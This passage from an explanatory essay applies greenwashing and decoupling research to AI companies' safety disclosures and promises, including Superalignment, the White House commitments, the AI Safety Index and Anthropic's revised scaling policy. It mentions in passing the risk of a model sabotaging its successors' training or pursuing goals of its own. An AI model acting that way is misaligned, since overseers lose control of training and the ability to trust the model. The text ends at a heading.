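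| Investors' prior estimate of the chance of success | Expected penalty of $10 million | Expected penalty of $40 million | Expected penalty of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Report only the success | Report both | Report both |
| 65% | Report only the success | Report only the success | Report both |
| 90% | Report only the success | Report nothing | Report nothing |

A moderate penalty is enough to make a company with a poor reputation honest, because it has little to lose by admitting a failure that investors already expected. A company with a middling reputation gains from announcing a success and would lose from admitting a failure, so it keeps greenwashing until the penalty is severe.

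The company with the best reputation instead goes silent when the expected penalty rises from $10 million to $40 million. At $10 million, reporting only the success makes its two activities worth about $172 million to investors after allowing for the penalty, compared with $164 million if it says nothing. At $40 million, reporting only the success is worth $150 million and silence about $155 million. Reporting both results would bring only $100 million. Investors expect this company to do well and know that its managers may not have the results yet, so silence doesn't look very suspicious. The higher penalty prevents the greenwash but also keeps investors from hearing about the success.

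Lyon and Maxwell call companies like this "uninformed greens". Their silence would be harder to excuse if their managers were better informed. If managers in the example knew each result 90% of the time, the company with the best reputation would report both results when the expected penalty was $100 million. Lyon and Maxwell therefore suggest that governments encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which help managers find out what their operations are doing. Routine testing could have the same effect at an AI company, apart from any faults it helped staff fix.

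The model assumes that investors draw correct conclusions from whatever they hear, but many receivers in the guessing game did not. If investors judged silent companies too favorably, withholding a failure would be more profitable, so the penalties needed to prevent it could be higher than the model implies. The model's activists also follow a fixed rule, whereas real campaigners choose their targets and can misjudge them.

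Some evidence supports the prediction about silence. Ben Lewis and fellow researcher Carlos studied companies connected with the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a stock index for companies with good sustainability records. *Green hush campaigns against sustainable businesses cause them to go silent*, from the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability, reports that activist campaigns led such companies to stop talking about their sustainability achievements. Lewis worried that this could slow the spread of good practices, which catch on when a prominent company such as Walmart adopts them.

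Companies also seem to adjust their claims to their audience. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* describes research in which Lyon and a colleague found that some companies understated their environmental progress. Growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to exaggerate it. Frontier AI companies are growing very fast and often need permission to build data centres, so the finding is a modest reason to examine their claims more closely.

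Lyon and Maxwell use the oil companies BP and Exxon as an example of uneven criticism. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for best greenwash for its Beyond Petroleum campaign. Exxon, which had been among the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention. An AI company that publishes a long and imperfect safety report could reasonably fear the same treatment, because critics have more to quote from it than from a company that publishes nothing.

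### Measuring selective disclosure

To study what companies leave out, a researcher needs some idea of what they could have disclosed. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, had this information for 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries, covering 2004 to 2007. An earlier version, *When Do Firms Greenwash*, covered 4,484 companies in 38 countries from 2005 to 2008, and the researchers' summary for an LSE blog gives 46 countries and the same years. Marquis and Toffel's draft of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* uses the same sample as the published article and explains the method in detail, though some of its estimates may differ slightly from the published ones.

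The researchers bought data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental damage in dollars. For each company, Trucost listed the pollutants and resources that mattered in its industries, estimated the damage from each, and checked which ones the company had reported with worldwide figures. A vague admission without a number did not count. The measure is then:

selective disclosure = share of relevant items disclosed − share of total damage disclosed

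A railway company might report 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%, which looks very open. If those 22 caused only 51% of the damage, its score would be 0.30, the difference between the two percentages. A company that reports 99 of 100 items but omits one that does 10,000 times as much damage as any of the others scores 0.98, almost the maximum of 1. A company that reports only its worst pollutant gets a negative score.

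The average score was −0.10, so companies on average disclosed a larger share of their damage than of the items on their list. Some companies scored as high as 0.63, so it was evidently possible to disclose many harmless figures while withholding the worst ones, but this wasn't typical.

Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. An increase of one standard deviation in damage was associated with a selective-disclosure score about 0.10 lower, or nearly half a standard deviation. These companies had more to hide, but Marquis and Toffel argue that they also attracted more scrutiny and had more to fear from exposure.

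The international comparisons fit that explanation. The link between damage and candour was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per person, and in countries that better protected civil liberties and political rights. Neither feature had a detectable effect on companies in general. Campaigners and a free press seem to have restrained mainly the companies likely to draw their attention. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange also disclosed less selectively, with an average score of −0.106 compared with −0.051 for the others.

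Carbon emissions may explain part of the result. A cement maker that reports only its greenhouse gases will look candid on this measure, because those gases do most of its damage. If heavy polluters tend to do most of their damage through carbon, and companies report carbon more often than anything else, those polluters could get low scores even if nobody had scrutinised them. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for each company's main industry and for whether its country had joined the Kyoto climate agreement, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Trucost also estimated much of the damage from companies' revenue and from typical pollution in their industries, so any errors in those estimates would affect the scores.

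Kim and Cheng's later study, *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, found a subtler kind of selective disclosure among American companies listed in New York from 2003 to 2016. Those with poor environmental records devoted more of their disclosures to matters with little effect on company finances, and less to matters that could cost investors money. They especially favored general commitments not tied to a specific outcome.

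These companies disclosed bad news as well as good, so a reader looking only for missing bad news could have thought them frank. The two studies are consistent because one ranks facts by damage to the environment and the other by their effect on profits, and a company can be open about harm to the public while staying guarded about anything that might move its share price.

### Transparency scores for AI companies

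Applying the first measure to an AI company would require a list of relevant facts about its models and an estimate of how much expected harm each one concerns. Suppose there are ten such facts and the company publishes eight, including its mathematics test scores, its terms of use and the results of a clinic project. The two it leaves out concern failed safeguards and attempts to steal the model. If the eight published facts concern only 30% of the expected harm, the company's selective disclosure score is 0.5.

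Nobody weights the harms of AI as Trucost does those of pollution, and observers would disagree about the weights. Somebody who mainly fears the theft of a dangerous model would give most of the weight to security failures, while somebody who mainly fears unemployment would give it to economic effects. They could therefore disagree about whether the same company is candid. They could at least state their weights and check whether using different ones changes which of the company's omissions are largest.

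The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known count of what AI companies disclose. It scores developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. Its 100 indicators cover how companies build their models, how the models work and how people use them.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
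|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The highest scores in the first edition ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. All eight companies that appeared in both of the first two editions improved, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 50 points, while OpenAI gained one.

The latest change, a drop of 17 points, exaggerates how much companies went backwards, although *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes it as a reversal of that progress. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators in 2025 and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. A company that published exactly what it had published a year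 earlier could have lost points. Measuring how much companies really changed would require scoring the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

The level of transparency is clearer than the trend. The average company satisfied about 41 of the 100 indicators, and Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) identifies training data and environmental impact as crucial subjects on which companies remain opaque. Training data can directly affect risk. Moonshot, for example, limited its model's hacking skill by removing material from training. Environmental impact matters for other reasons and has little to do with how a model might behave.

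Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of the 2025 index. The index's researchers suggest that these companies share a reason to avoid a low score but have little reason to seek a high one. If silence counted as bad news, the most open of the five would have scored well above the others and forced them to disclose more. Their similar scores look more like pooling, and they give outsiders little help in telling which company is more careful.

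Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the researchers scored considerably higher on the index. Some of the difference presumably reflects greater transparency, since writing a report can involve publishing new information. But the index also partly measures willingness to do the paperwork, and large companies can spare staff for it more easily than small ones.

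A total score also gives every indicator equal weight. A company could earn 60 points from the 60 easiest disclosures and withhold the few facts that would worry people most. Anyone using the index to judge risk should therefore check which indicators a company missed before looking at its total. Even a perfect score would show only that the company had published the information, which might itself be alarming.

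### What OpenAI's articles emphasise

A company can also choose what to emphasise. Wilfley and colleagues studied OpenAI's public language and found that the company wrote differently for different readers. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 16 of 424 website articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). In eleven of the 16 articles, it appeared only once. It appeared most often in an article announcing a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included the word.

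By July 2025, OpenAI had applied the tag "Ethics & Safety" to 52 articles in the research section of its website, but only 7 mentioned ethics in the text. Two of the three publications that discussed ethics most were written with outside partners, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that such collaborations give OpenAI more reason to address the subject explicitly.

The study's word counts can mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in the 2017 website articles, mostly as a term from reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding good results. In that field, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. The word usually referred to governance only in later years. Yearly totals also depend on how much OpenAI published, so the sharp rise in "safety" after 2022 may partly reflect an increase in publishing.

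The larger problem is that a company's vocabulary shows what it emphasizes but not what it leaves out. Nobody can tell from 687 uses of "safe" in one year whether OpenAI left out a failed test, because the researchers had no list of what the company knew. Marquis and colleagues had such a baseline in Trucost's list of pollutants. Outsiders can get one for an AI company from former staff, leaked documents or an inspector with access, but each has drawbacks. Former staff may hold a grudge, for instance, and leaks can be as selective as press releases.

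### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI may have held back some research findings, though this is disputed. WIRED, a technology magazine, reported in December 2025 that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI could harm the economy. Its sources, four unnamed current and former insiders, said the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team.

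One of the two, the economist Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. According to WIRED's sources, Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that tension was growing between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Cunningham declined to comment to the magazine.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the team does rigorous work on how people use AI and how it affects the economy, including where it may cause disruption. The company also said it had hired its first chief economist and expanded its economic research. In an internal memo that WIRED obtained, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects. He added that because the company puts the technology into the world, it should build solutions as well as describe problems.

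Kwon's argument is a good reason to do more than research, but it doesn't explain why a company would delay or soften a finding. However, anonymous sources can mistake an editor's ordinary objections for suppression, and a weak study deserves rejection even if its conclusion is inconvenient to the people rejecting it. Still, the two departures make the complaint somewhat more credible.

Suppose OpenAI's economists completed ten sound studies, five with encouraging results and five with worrying ones, and the company published all the encouraging studies but only one of the worrying ones. Each of the six papers could be accurate, yet a reader who averaged them would badly underestimate the danger. To find out whether anything like this had happened, outsiders would need to know which studies the team started and what became of each one, because more papers from the same team, however rigorous,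 would not settle it.

### Good reasons to withhold

AI companies ought to keep some facts private. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help someone carry one out, and a description of how engineers protect a model's files could help a thief. Anthropic had a sound reason not to list the unpatched flaws its partners in Project Glasswing found. Training methods can be very valuable to competitors, and a company forced to give them away would have less reason to invest in new ones. Publishing them might even increase risk if it helped less careful developers catch up.

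These drawbacks of publishing make silence weaker evidence of a low score. In the example of the five scored companies, suppose that publishing a certificate reveals trade secrets worth 15 points of reputation. The company that scored 30 would net 15 by publishing, less than the 20 that outsiders assign to a silent company, so it stays quiet. The company that scored 10 also stays quiet, and it benefits because outsiders can't tell it apart from the company with a legitimate reason. An outsider who assumed the worst of every silent company would underrate the one that scored 30.

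The amount of detail a company withholds helps readers judge the reason it gives. Publishing instructions for defeating a safeguard is dangerous, but reporting that testers defeated it, and how many attempts they needed, usually isn't. When a company cites security and withholds a summary of the results along with the instructions, security justifies only part of the omission.

Readers can also compare how a company treats good and bad results of the same kind. Suppose it runs 20 tests for dangerous knowledge, and 10 turn out well and 10 badly. If it publishes 9 of the good results and 2 of the bad ones, a policy of keeping the whole subject secret can't explain the difference. The imbalance doesn't prove bad faith, because a failed test may reveal a weakness that attackers could use and a successful one would not. But a company that gave this reason would need to explain why publishing even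 the number of failures was dangerous.

A company can make its omissions more credible by deciding in advance what it will publish. If it announces before a test that it will release the overall result within three months, good or bad, outsiders can check whether it did. A rule the company writes after seeing the result is much less reassuring, because managers can choose one that excludes bad news. A claim that a fact must stay secret is also harder to believe when similar companies have published the same kind of fact for years without apparent harm.

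Some facts are too sensitive for any public summary, but the company can show them to an outside expert it trusts to keep them private. After reading the full results, the expert can confirm that the published account is fair without repeating the details. This confirmation is more credible if the company did not choose the expert and cannot edit what the expert writes.

By these standards, OpenAI would find it hard to justify withholding a sound study of job losses. An estimate of how many bookkeepers AI might replace doesn't help anyone build a weapon. It might draw on confidential customer data, but economists regularly publish results from such data without identifying anyone. Poor quality would be a legitimate reason to hold a study back if the company was equally strict about studies with more favorable conclusions. Outside economists could check this if they could read the rejected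 drafts alongside the published papers.

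## What becomes of safety promises after they are announced

A company that promises to publish its test results, good or bad, gains some trust as soon as it makes the promise. It has to keep the promise later, when fewer people are watching and the results may be embarrassing. AI companies' showcases often include similar promises, such as to give a share of computing power to safety research or to pause if a model proves too dangerous. By Spence's test, a promise is evidence of lower risk only if a high-risk company would be more likely to break it and somebody would notice. Studies of chemical, oil and other companies give some idea of how often people notice broken promises.

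### How policy and practice come apart

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation may adopt a policy and then largely ignore it. People expect a respectable organisation to have certain things, such as a safety department or a complaints procedure, and organisations that have them find it easier to attract money, staff and customers. But the procedures may be expensive, contradict one another or get in the way of the work. Managers can avoid the conflict by keeping the procedure on paper and letting staff carry on as before, which gives them a reason not to inspect the work too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of policy from practice decoupling. It doesn't require anyone to lie, because people can sincerely assume that their colleagues are following the policy.

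Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described two forms of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In one, policy-practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't do what its policy requires. For example, James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that some large American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, which pleases investors, and then didn't carry them out. Companies were more likely to do this when the chief executive had more power over the board.

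In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out its policy, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied efforts to diversify management at 708 American workplaces. Many employers held diversity training, but it did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. Making specific people responsible for diversifying management worked better.

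Bromley and Powell thought means-ends decoupling was becoming more common, partly because outsiders increasingly ask for proof that a policy is being carried out. A company can satisfy them with training records and completed checklists even if the harm the policy was meant to prevent continues.

Boards may be able to narrow the gap between what a company says and what it does. *Governing Corporate Social Responsibility Decoupling* (Gull, Hussain and colleagues, 2022) compared listed companies' social responsibility disclosures with their performance across 41 countries. The two were closer in companies whose boards had a committee for the subject, especially a large and independent one with long-serving members. The committee may not have caused the difference, because companies that already took their promises seriously may have been more likely to set one up. The paper also cites research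 suggesting that some companies create these committees for show.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to follow. In its early years the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no explicit penalties for companies that broke the codes.

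Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

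Because dirtier companies were more likely to join, a simple comparison with non-members could make the programme look worse than it was. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether a plant would be in the programme, assuming that those characteristics did not otherwise affect the plant's pollution. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

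The assumption could be wrong, because a head office that neglects pollution at one plant may neglect it at others. But King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion by a different method, so it is reasonable to doubt that the codes reduced pollution.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care had cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. If so, an AI company might be more likely to keep a promise to protect its models from theft, which would also hurt its business, than a promise to delay a profitable launch for the public's sake.

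### Oil companies' words, pledges and spending

*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (2022), by Mei Li, Gregory Trencher and Jusen Asuka, compares the companies' words with their actions more directly. It counts climate and clean-energy terms in their annual reports from 2009 to 2020, sorts their strategies into pledges and concrete actions, and examines their investment, production and earnings.

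The companies' use of climate language grew fastest. BP's mentions of "climate change" rose from 22 to 326 over the period. Pledges also increased, particularly at BP and Shell, but actions lagged behind. From 2010 to 2018, clean energy accounted for about 2.3% of capital spending at BP, 1.3% at Shell and 0.2% at Chevron and ExxonMobil. Li and colleagues concluded that the companies were not moving to clean-energy business models and that accusations of greenwashing appeared well founded.

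The companies published little about their clean-energy spending, so the percentages are approximate. Some of the pledges were too recent for anyone to expect results by 2020. But BP's pledge lasted only until 2025, when the company cut its planned annual investment in low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion and raised its spending on oil and gas.

Wilfley and colleagues counted safety terms on OpenAI's website but had no spending figures to compare with the counts. A study like Li's would need to compare the money, staff time and computing power an AI company devotes to safety each year with what it devotes to new capabilities, but companies rarely publish either figure.

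### Emissions targets that expired in 2020

A deadline should make a promise easier to check, provided the company keeps reporting on it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed up 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. By the companies' own accounts, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 stopped reporting on theirs, so outsiders could not tell whether they had met them.

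After companies announced the targets, their press coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings improved. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, press coverage, ratings or environmental proposals from shareholders when companies missed their targets. The media reported only three of the 88 failures.

With so little attention, even a severe penalty does little to deter a company from making promises it won't keep. In the earlier example of a gated launch, failing the safety test cost a company $1 billion. If outsiders noticed only three of every 88 failures, the expected cost would be about $34 million, and a high-risk company could easily afford to make the promise.

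The 61% who met their targets show that voluntary promises have some value, although some of the targets were probably easy. AI companies also get more scrutiny from journalists, researchers and former staff than a typical manufacturer with a carbon target does, because there are few of them. This makes them more likely to be caught if they break a well-known promise, as OpenAI's experience suggests.

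### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort over that period.

The phrase "secured to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, it would have had to give the team 20,000. If it had a million chips by 2027, those 20,000 would be only 2% of the total, and OpenAI would still have kept its word. The announcement also left unclear whether the team would get its full share immediately or gradually, and it gave outsiders no way to check.

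Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the work into other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

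The team did real work. It published research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have remembered the promise as more generous than it was. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and few people were better placed to know what the team had received. Quarterly figures for the team's computing power would have shown whether OpenAI kept its promise.

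This looks like policy-practice decoupling, whatever OpenAI intended by the promise. Competing teams wanted the same chips, and a product launch had a deadline and paying customers, which the promise lacked. The public found out mainly because Leike, a senior researcher, was willing to resign and complain. If he had stayed or left quietly, the promise might have lapsed as unnoticed as most of the emissions targets.

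### Scoring the White House commitments

In the same month as the Superalignment announcement, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing their models, sharing information about risks, protecting the files that make up a model (its weights) from theft, and publishing more about their systems. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

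In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text, and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

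OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which joined ten months after the others, scored lowest, with four points (13%). The average was 53%.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
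| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The companies did best at describing what their products can do, which also helps to sell them. Their weakest commitment was protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower one.)

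The last of the eight commitments was to work on society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early. A company could therefore earn a point for a project suited to a showcase, and that point counted as much as one for an insider-threat programme.

The scores also depend on what each company chose to publish. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and news reports and gave no credit for unpublished work, although the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security would score zero on it if it published nothing, while a company with poor security could score well by publishing a good document. Some secrecy about security is justified, but at least one company had published something about each of the three security items, so some openness was evidently possible.

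Even perfect evidence that a company tests its models wouldn't show that it does so because of its commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic might have done most of the same things without making any. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a specific goal, apply to the companies for which they make sense, and define what evidence would show that a company had met them. They suggest that companies could report on their progress after six months, including what they had changed.

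### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a more recent and broader comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition, released in July, was still the latest listed on the institute's website in early December.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

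| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, Summer 2026 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
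| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, which could happen if one reviewer scored slightly differently. The fall in xAI's score is much larger, and the gap between the top three companies and the rest is too wide to explain by chance.

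The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan (2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*) that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their pledges depend on what competitors do, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs entirely.

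At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of them would pause only if well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everybody could verify. None of them said what should trigger the pause, what should end it or who would decide.

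A promise to stop if everybody else stops requires nothing of a company until the others agree, so it is weak evidence that the company would stop. It could still be useful if every company would prefer a general pause to a race, because saying so helps governments see that an agreement is possible. The companies could make the offer more believable by proposing what would trigger the pause and how to verify it, because they would then risk somebody accepting it.

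The Index also found signs of both kinds of decoupling. Its reviewers rated Meta's written whistleblower policy as reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging it, which is a gap between policy and practice. OpenAI showed a gap between means and ends when it disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after staff had been using it widely for some time. The tests took place, but they could not have protected anybody from problems during that earlier period.

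The graders' views are relevant to interpreting the Index. The Future of Life Institute says the Index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action and that several panel members share its fears. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that sincerely disagreed with the statement could lose marks for its opinion. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their models openly and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

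These objections affect the grades more than the finding about pauses. A panel of optimists might have given Anthropic an A for its safety plans and disagreed about whether changing its policy was a mistake, but they would have read the same two versions of that policy.

### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each one. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

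Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than safety. And a single company could not meet some of the later requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an interview in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

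Whether competition justifies a careful company's decision not to pause depends on how much a pause would raise its rivals' risk. Suppose the company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and each of its four rivals has a 3% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 12.4%. If the company paused and its customers and staff went to the rivals, their risk might rise to 3.5% each, which would raise the total to 13.3% and make the pause harmful. But if their risk rose only to 3.2%, the total would fall to 12.2% and the pause would be worthwhile. Nobody knows the real figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that they justify carrying on.

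The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. A second list covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were at first concerned about losing the commitment to pause but came to see the update more favourably. They point out that the old promise was never as firm as it looked, because the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause,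 and they think it is better for the company to be honest about this than to make a promise it wouldn't keep.

They also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Similarly, in Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwashing, harsher penalties can lead a company to reveal less.

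Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, accepts some of the blame for the misunderstanding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise and "Anthropic is responsible for that". While it lasted, that impression could have improved Anthropic's reputation with regulators, recruits and customers. Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he treats the rewrite as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

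Weakening the policy to match practice makes Anthropic's statements more accurate, and it may reduce any reputational cover the old promise provided, but it doesn't make a model safer. The more someone believed that Anthropic would have paused, the more they should now raise their estimate of the risk from its future models.

### Revision or retreat

A safety policy that never changed would be a bad one. Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in 2023, when language models were mostly chatbots. By 2026 they could run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Tests can turn out to be useless, and new dangers can appear. Version 3.0 added the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems sabotages the training of its successors. Few people would want Anthropic to ignore that risk because the 2023 version didn't mention it.

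The timing of a change can help outsiders judge it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, then put that level into effect for the first time later that month. On 10 February 2026, according to Anthropic's record of its policy changes, the company concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but said this was becoming hard to rule out. A model that could do so would have crossed a threshold that obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

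Both changes might have been sensible. The old threshold may have been a poor guide to danger, and Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. But when a company relaxes a rule just before the rule would apply, it gives people reason to suspect that it acted for cost or convenience. It could reduce that suspicion by announcing revisions long before they matter, or by having someone outside the company approve any that weaken a safeguard.

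Other revisions have made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint in March that Anthropic would be evaluating its own work. Independent assessments by groups such as METR can address this concern more fully.

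If companies revised their safety promises only because they had learned more, some revisions would tighten the rules at real expense to the company and others would loosen them. Anthropic's record is mixed, but the promise it gave up, the pause, was its most expensive. Three competitors also retreated from their promises, which makes competition a more likely cause than the character of one company's managers. Competition would probably put pressure on those managers' successors too.

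### The Paris Call

In Paris on 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed another set of joint promises, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The text has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

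A joint promise could in principle solve the problem Anthropic complained about, because each company would know the others were bound too. This one can't while Google and Meta are free to ignore it and each signatory decides for itself when testing is appropriate. Anybody who tries to score the promise in two years by the standards Wang and colleagues recommend will have trouble saying what would count as breaking it. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general at least gives a public official a reason to ask whether the company has complied.

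The promise to share alerts is more useful. If a serious incident becomes public and the other signatories never received a warning, they will know somebody failed to send one. The Paris Call is also only a few weeks old, and the White House commitments were similarly vague when companies began to publish more about their testing. For now, a company's signature is weak evidence about its risk, since signing required almost nothing of it.

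### When a company promises more

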